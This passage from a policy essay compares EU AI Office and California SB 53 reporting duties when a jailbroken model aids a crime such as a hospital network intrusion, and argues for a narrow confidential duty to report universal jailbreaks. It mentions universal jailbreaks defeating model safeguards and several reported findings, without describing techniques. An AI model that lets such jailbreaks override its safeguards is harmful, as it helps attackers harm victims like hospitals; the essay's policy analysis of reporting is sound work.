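The two sets of rules differ once somebody uses a jailbreak. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's network, the developer would probably have five days to tell the AI Office after learning of the model's role, or two if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital. California might never receive a report, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the definition also requires the model to have acted without meaningful human oversight, so it wouldn't cover an attack in which a criminal directed each step.

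A jailbreak can still create other duties. Companies that sign the European code must give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that explanation. A universal jailbreak that defeated the main safeguards might well do so. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company whose framework promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks would have a legal reason to do it.

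The Forum argues that companies should share near-misses and other early warnings through voluntary channels, because a broad reporting duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing. Its members are the companies that would have to report, but the worry about volume is realistic. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in a single model, and many were presumably variations on the same few methods.

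A narrow reporting duty would avoid most of these problems. Lawmakers could require developers to report confidentially within a few days of confirming that a universal jailbreak works on a released model and gives attackers substantial help they couldn't get elsewhere. One report could cover related variants and leave out the full prompt. Amazon's finding wouldn't have qualified, based on Anthropic's account of it, but the jailbreak AISI found in GPT-5.5 might have if it still worked after the release.
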